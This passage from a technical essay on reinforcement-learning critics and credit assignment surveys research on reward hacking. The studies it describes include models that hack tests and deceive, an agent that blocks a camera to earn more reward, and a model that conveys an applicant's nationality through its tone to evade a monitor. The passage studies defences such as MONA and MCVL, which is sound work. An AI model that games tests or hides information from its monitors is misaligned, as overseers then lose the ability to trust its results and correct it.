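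In this report's terms, supervised training on selected answers gives every token in them the same positive multiplier and gives rejected answers a multiplier of zero. Someone with a record of only the outcomes would see credit for honest code and none for hacks, and would wrongly predict a more honest model. But the sentences about passing tests in the selected answers received the same credit, so a record of the whole text would have given some warning.

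The effect depended on the starting model. GPT-4o hacked more after training on the same data without the instruction, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already had high rates of hacking, hacked less. All three hacked more than they did after training with the instruction. Because the effect appeared in different models, Azarbal and Gillioz conclude that the examples did not work only through hidden quirks of GPT-4o-mini's writing.

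Turner, who had suggested the idea, called the result a win for the view that reward reinforces earlier computations. A commenter replied that it supports a narrower claim. When a model writes out its reasoning, the reasoning is part of the output, so training makes that line of reasoning more common. But training may not strengthen the hidden computation that produced the words, because it makes whichever change most easily raises their probability, which could mean strengthening a different computation.

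Training on the code without the reasoning would have helped to separate these explanations, and Azarbal agreed that it would be valuable. The data were also off-policy, since the model would rarely have written such reasoning without the instruction. Some of the effect may therefore come from imitating a model that had been told to cheat.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reverses the method. The model generates answers under a neutral prompt or one that discourages misbehaviour, and is then trained as if it had written them under a more permissive prompt. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each neutral request, and a judge that rewarded tricks such as inserting keywords chose the best. Standard training on the chosen answers increased the model's use of such tricks. When the training prompt included an instruction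 to overfit to the evaluation criteria, their use fell below its starting level. When the instruction was *not* to overfit, their use rose the most. These results were averages over five runs.

This is strong evidence that the multiplier alone doesn't determine what a model learns. The judge and the rule for choosing answers were the same, and only the prompt in the update changed. That prompt affects the score, because a token's probability depends on the text before it. When the prompt asks for a trick, a trick is already more probable, so the update does less to increase the model's general tendency to use tricks.

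Another experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B using GRPO and a reward model that scored undetected lies above honest answers. Ordinary training raised the rate of deception by up to 48.6 percentage points. When the model wrote its answers with an instruction to be honest, then trained on those answers with the instruction removed, the rate fell by 1.7 points. This comparison is less controlled, because the two policies soon wrote different answers and so received different advantages. Even random instructions could reduce deception, apparently because changing the prompt interacts with GRPO's clipping.

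Turner suggests how a developer could use the same technique to create a reward optimiser on purpose. The developer would tell a model to complete its tasks in order to maximise a numerical reward, then train it on the results with that instruction removed. If the tasks and answers were otherwise the same as in ordinary training, the only difference would be the model's stated reason for doing the tasks.

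### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have held the reward function fixed, varied only the critic or baseline, and measured what the agent pursues outside its training conditions. Zhu and colleagues' comparison effectively varied the baseline, but it measured accuracy and variety on mathematics problems. The experiments with changed prompts measured behaviour more directly, but they varied the score.

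peligrietzer proposed a related test. An agent would learn a game that rewards jumping high, then encounter green potions that weaken its jump but multiply its reward enough to make drinking them worthwhile. peligrietzer tentatively guessed that the agent would try the potions and then avoid them, because it already had a strong tendency to avoid whatever weakened its jump. Drinking a potion would have a positive advantage, so a lasting refusal would be evidence against predicting the agent's values from advantage as well as from reward. peligrietzer had not run the experiment when someone asked about the result.

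Researchers could test the critic's role more directly in Keys and Chests by training two agents with the same reward for opening chests and separate actor and critic networks. One critic would receive the whole screen as input, and the other would receive it with every key erased. The first critic's value estimate should jump when the agent picks up a key. The second critic's prediction error would come only when the chest opened, and with $\lambda$ at 0.95, less than a tenth of that error would count towards the advantage for picking up a key 50 steps earlier.

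Both agents would train until they opened the same number of chests, then play in mazes with too many keys. If the values claim is right, the agent whose critic could see keys should collect more useless keys. Repeating the comparison with $\lambda$ set to 1, where neither critic affects the average update, would help show whether any difference came from the critics' effect on credit or from chance.

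## Could alignment be improved by designing the critic?

If the agent whose critic could see keys collected more useless ones in the proposed Keys and Chests comparison, supporting the values claim, a developer might try to influence what an agent wants by choosing what its critic assigns high value to. A critic used only as a state baseline offers little scope for this, because it cannot change the average update. It can affect the outcome through chance variation in finite samples, but that effect is hard to control. To have more influence, the critic must be used for bootstrapping, or its output must depend on the action.

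### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Developers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that is always safe to add. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, which can be any function of the state, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

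to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$.

Suppose the designer of the tidying robot wants to encourage it to pick up socks. A flat bonus of 0.5 for each pick-up would reward the robot for dropping a sock and picking it up again. If the designer instead assigns a potential of 0.5 to holding a sock, the robot gains 0.5 for picking one up and loses 0.5 for letting go. The table shows total rewards without discounting.

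| Behaviour | Original reward | With a flat bonus | With a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the sock in the basket | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Picks the sock up and drops it on the floor ten times | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Leaves the sock alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The potentials cancel over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

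If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the robot cannot influence that. Likewise, the return from any later state $s_t$ changes by $-\Phi(s_t)$ whichever action the robot takes. The bonus therefore acts as a baseline. Schulman and colleagues show that it lowers $Q$ and $V$ by the same amount, which leaves every advantage unchanged.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other change except rescaling the reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this work to the full set of transformations that preserve the optimal policies.

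These results concern which policies are optimal and don't establish which policy training reaches. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial $Q$ estimates include the potential. A designer can therefore give the same hint through the initial estimates.

A bootstrapping critic resembles reward shaping because the shaped reward $r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ equals the TD error when $\Phi$ is the critic's estimate. As Schulman and colleagues point out, GAE sums these shaped rewards with a discount of $\gamma\lambda$ instead of $\gamma$. When $\lambda$ is below 1, this steeper discount keeps the potentials from cancelling, so a wrong critic can bias the average update.

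A developer could exploit this, but it can have unwanted side effects. For example, a critic that overvalues holding a sock encourages the robot to pick socks up, but also to hang on to them. Suppose the critic always rates holding a sock 1 too high, $\lambda$ is 0.95 and there is no discounting. If the robot lets go ten steps after picking up a sock, the error adds $1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$ to the advantage of picking it up. Once the robot is holding the sock, the error lowers the advantage of its current action by 1 if it lets go immediately, but by only 0.60 if it lets go ten steps later.

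### An overseer's foresight instead of a learned one

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, change where an agent's foresight comes from. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. They focus on hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to earn undeserved reward later. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it trains the agent to choose

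$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\,r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,\big]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps no longer affect the update for an earlier one. In an actor-critic method, this amounts to replacing the critic's estimate of the future with an overseer's forecast, which must not depend on what actually happens next.

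In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. The test-writing reward counted a tenth as much as the reward for passing the tests. Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both score 1 for correctness, and the model's code passes 60% of the thorough ones and all of the easy ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the return for writing tests is $0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7$ for thorough tests and $0.1 + 1 = 1.1$ for easy ones. Under MONA, it is 0.1 either way, so training does not reward easy tests over thorough ones.

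Over ten runs per method, ordinary training produced simple tests and a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate high-quality tests. MONA produced better code with a lower measured reward. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. This made the setting artificial, and they think it affected exploration in subtle ways.

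In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality on the applications greatly reduced this model's reward but hardly affected the MONA model's. The MONA model's reward was close to the best possible without using nationality.

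Farquhar and colleagues describe the ordinary model as learning to evade the monitor, but one of their runs casts some doubt on this. They accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, yet it still hid it. They suggest that the original model already tended not to mention nationality.

The researchers could study longer plans in a small grid world, where an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can score with two boxes if it uses one to block the camera, and this increases its total reward as long as the plan takes fewer than 100 extra steps. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's forecasts,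 the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but there was still a horizon that gave good performance without hacking.

Hacking returned when the approval depended on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval for each rewritten application. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality in its decision. A critic trained on outcomes would have the same weakness, because it can learn that a certain tone leads to high reward without anyone noticing why.

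MONA may also make an agent less capable. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert. The trained policy takes the action with the largest advantage under the *expert's* policy, which is one step of policy improvement beyond imitating the expert. But it would probably not find a move as surprising as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, because the overseer would not have approved of such a move. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems.

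The MONA paper does not claim that its method guarantees safety. Looking fewer steps ahead is not always safer or less rewarding. In one small example, a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91. A model could still stumble on a multi-step hack whose first step looked good, or pursue one because of a disposition acquired elsewhere. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as code that checks for the expected test cases and returns the listed answers.

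### Rewarding progress measured under another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, also use advantages from a policy other than the one being trained, but to make language models better at mathematics. They reward each step of an answer by how much it changes the chance that a separate *prover* policy $\mu$ would reach the correct answer. If the prover would succeed 40% of the time before the step and 70% afterwards, the step earns 0.3. The multiplier for the step becomes

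$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\,A^\mu(s,a)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the progress reward.

Using the policy's own advantage as the progress reward would add nothing. Setlur and colleagues write that this gives exactly the same update as outcome rewards alone, although on average the update is $1 + \alpha$ times as large, which is equivalent to using a larger step size.

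Even with a separate prover, the method works only because each step gets credit for its own progress and not for the progress that follows. Adding a step to an answer has a predictable result, so the prover's advantage is a difference between two potentials. Summed from step $h$ to the end of an answer with final reward $R$, these advantages come to

$$\sum_{k=h}^{H} A^\mu(s_k,a_k) = R - V^\mu(s_h)$$

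which is the outcome reward with a different baseline. A program that used the whole sum would leave the average update pointing in its original direction.

A prover that is too strong is useless because it succeeds after any step. Setlur and colleagues often used a best-of-$K$ prover, which samples $K$ answers and keeps the best. If the original policy succeeds with probability $p$, this prover succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^K$. The table compares a poor step, from which the original policy succeeds 10% of the time, with a better one, from which it succeeds 30% of the time.

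| Answers sampled by the prover | Success after the poor step | Success after the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

When Setlur and colleagues searched for answers with the smallest of their three Gemma models, a prover that sampled four answers worked better than one that sampled two or 32. A weaker prover can help a stronger policy. In reinforcement learning, the 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover both for itself and for the 9-billion-parameter model. Training with progress rewards raised test accuracy by more than 7% over training with outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy about six times faster.

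The progress rewards also preserved variety. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes alone solved fewer problems than it had before reinforcement learning, much like the models that Zhu and colleagues trained only on correct answers. The model trained with progress rewards did better at every number of attempts tested, up to 128. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to crediting useful steps even in wrong answers.

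This is good evidence that a developer can change what a model learns by choosing whose advantages to use, but weaker evidence about alignment, because the tests measured accuracy on problems with known answers. The method also keeps the outcome reward and estimates progress by letting the prover finish each answer. In the loan task, approval based on a frozen model's decisions brought hacking back. Progress rewards are therefore better suited to tasks where a program can reliably check the result than to tasks where the reward may be wrong.

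### Letting the current critic screen new experience

Turner's imagined agent avoided blueberries to protect its current aims. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method, MCVL, in which the training program does something similar for the agent by examining each new experience before the agent learns from it.

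MCVL maintains a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and a critic that estimates $Q$. If an observed reward is close to the prediction, the program accepts the experience. Otherwise it makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it. It then runs the two resulting policies and scores them with the *current* reward model and critic:

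$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n\,\hat Q(s_n,a_n)$$

If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the program discards the experience and restarts the episode.

In one grid world, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives a reward of 5 whenever the agent steps on it. Ordinary training leads the agent to visit this cell repeatedly and push the box the wrong way. MCVL forecasts that learning from this reward would make the agent push the box down. The current critic rates that behaviour poorly, so MCVL rejects the experience. In a variant where collecting the reward does not interfere with the task, MCVL accepts the experience. A rule that rejected surprising rewards would lose this useful information, and it did worse in the experiments.

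Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while the ordinary algorithms hacked the reward. In the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

MCVL depends on what the critic has learned before it encounters the hack. Without pretraining on experience free of hacking, MCVL did no better than ordinary training. In the box task, 300 steps of pretraining were enough in every run. Comparing the agent before and after a single update was unreliable, because by the time the policy changed, the critic and reward model already rated the new behaviour highly.

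Much of the protection may come from the reward model. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the screening and trained the agent on a frozen copy of the pretrained reward model, it matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The agent did badly where the reward model had errors, so the screening did add some protection. In another task, a bucket made every tomato look watered, and MCVL avoided exploiting this only because the researchers gave it a model of the world that tracked which tomatoes were really wet.

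Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the score is always within $\epsilon$ of a policy's true return, accepting an experience can make the forecast policy at most $2\epsilon$ worse than it would otherwise have been. The bound applies to one decision at a time, so small losses could add up over thousands of decisions. It also gives no protection if the critic already assigns the hack a high value. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent can collect boosts forever instead of finishing the course. If its reward model has learned to score boosts highly, MCVL will accept experiences of collecting them.

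### A cap on reinforcement

ACTDE, which subtracts $Q$ instead of $V$, limits how much one kind of reward can strengthen a behaviour. This could prevent a rare hack from becoming common. Suppose a hack earns 1, honest work earns 0.8, and the policy tries the hack once in 10,000 attempts. With equal step sizes and a critic that starts at zero, ACTDE multiplies the odds of the hack against honest work by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.2. A policy trained with ordinary policy gradient would, given enough time and samples, end up hacking every time.

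As with wireheading, the cap fails when the reward is large. If a faulty reward function gave the hack a reward of 10, the agent would eventually hack about half the time, so a developer would also have to limit the reward. And an excellent solution that the policy rarely finds would stay as rare as a hack with the same reward.

A developer who already knew about a hack could start the critic's estimate for it at 1, and ACTDE would then never reinforce it. But it would be simpler to stop rewarding the hack. Turner and Einhorn did not test ACTDE against reward hacking. The KL penalty that many developers already use would impose the same cap in a bandit.

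### Reward models that may already measure advantage

In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. Developers usually assume that people prefer the output with more total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people instead prefer the output that contains better decisions.

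Two clips each show an agent taking two steps, with a reward of −1 per step. In one it walks towards its goal, and in the other it walks away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, but most people would prefer the first. The second has a *regret* of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. In earlier work, Knox and others found that regret predicts human preferences better than total reward does.

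If people judge by regret, the reward model learns something close to the *optimal advantage*:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Here $Q^*$ and $V^*$ assume that the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Unlike the ordinary advantage, the optimal advantage does not depend on the current policy. For the robot beside the sock, the ordinary advantage was +1 for picking it up and −1 for driving past. If the returns of 5 and 3 are also the best available after each action, the optimal advantages are 0 and −2. The best action always has an optimal advantage of 0, so no action has a positive one.

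Using the exact optimal advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because it is the original reward shaped by the potential $V^*$. It can also speed up learning, because the best action in every state now has the highest immediate reward. In small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that an agent learned faster from the optimal advantage than from the true reward, even when the advantage was estimated.

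Errors in the estimate can teach the robot the wrong behaviour. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step's score does not change which clip has the higher total, so the constant can't be determined from the comparisons. Suppose the robot could end its episode now, leaving three objects on the floor, or finish tidying in 60 more steps. The optimal advantages total −3 for stopping and 0 for finishing. If the reward model scores every step 0.1 too low, the totals become −3.1 and −6, and the robot learns to stop early. If it scores every step 0.1 too high, the robot can get a higher total by never finishing.

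Knox and colleagues tested for this in 1,080 runs by checking whether an agent could gain or lose reward by going in a loop. They compared using the learned scores as a reward with choosing the highest-scoring action. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs, and the bias towards or against ending the episode predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Including clips that continued past the end of an episode, with no further reward, reduced the error but did not remove it. Knox and colleagues generated all these preferences by computer according to the regret model, so the experiments show what would happen if people judged this way but do not test whether they do.

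The mistake probably does little harm in ordinary language model training, where developers treat each response as a separate one-step task. They also subtract a baseline for each prompt, which would remove a constant error or $V^*$ itself. The mistake could cause problems if a developer added up a reward model's scores over a long conversation. The language model might then learn to prolong the conversation or cut it short because of an arbitrary constant in the scores.

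### Would a better reward do the same work?

A critic trained on a flawed reward function learns to predict the flawed reward. If the camera above the basket counts a sock on the rim as a success, an accurate critic will rate throws at the rim highly and help the robot learn them. MONA and MCVL avoid this by adding information that the reward lacks, which MONA gets from an overseer's judgement and MCVL from experience without hacking. That information probably matters more than where it enters the algorithm. A developer could also use it to correct the reward.

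A designed critic can also be wrong in ways that the policy learns to exploit. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step by a strong prover's chance of success from that point, rather than by how much the step raised that chance, their models learned only to rephrase the question. An ordinary critic eventually lowers its estimate for a state that brings no reward, as in the detour example. An overseer who never looks at outcomes isn't corrected in this way, and a MONA agent still has an incentive to make its actions look better than they are. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a single misleading action is often easier to spot than a misleading plan spread over many actions. They call this a pragmatic argument, and it requires steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

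Richard Ngo made a more general case for working on rewards in his reply to Turner's 2022 essay. Turner had advised researchers to stop looking for an objective that would be safe to maximise and to concentrate on growing good cognition inside the agent. Ngo agreed that a reward function does not define an agent's motivations. But he argued that improving rewards step by step, including rewards that depend on the network's internal activity, is a very good way to move an agent towards the kind of thinking we want, and that we have few other ways to do it. He also thought researchers should worry less about the extreme behaviour that would maximise a reward function, because it won't come up in training, and more about the feedback the agent actually receives.

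Turner answered that he had little idea how to improve a reward function in this sense, because nobody knows how a schedule of rewards produces particular thoughts in an agent. The same difficulty applies at least as strongly to critics. A developer who raises the critic's estimate for holding a sock can calculate the change in the advantage but cannot predict whether the robot will come to value tidiness, socks or the feeling of a full gripper.

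The loan experiment shows that improving the reward is not the only way to improve alignment. Both models received the same rewards for their summaries and decisions, but only the model whose summaries got credit for later decisions learned to covertly pass on nationality. But removing that credit also changed the objective from the total reward to the reward for each step. Optimising the two different objectives explains the difference in behaviour without assuming that either model acquired new values.
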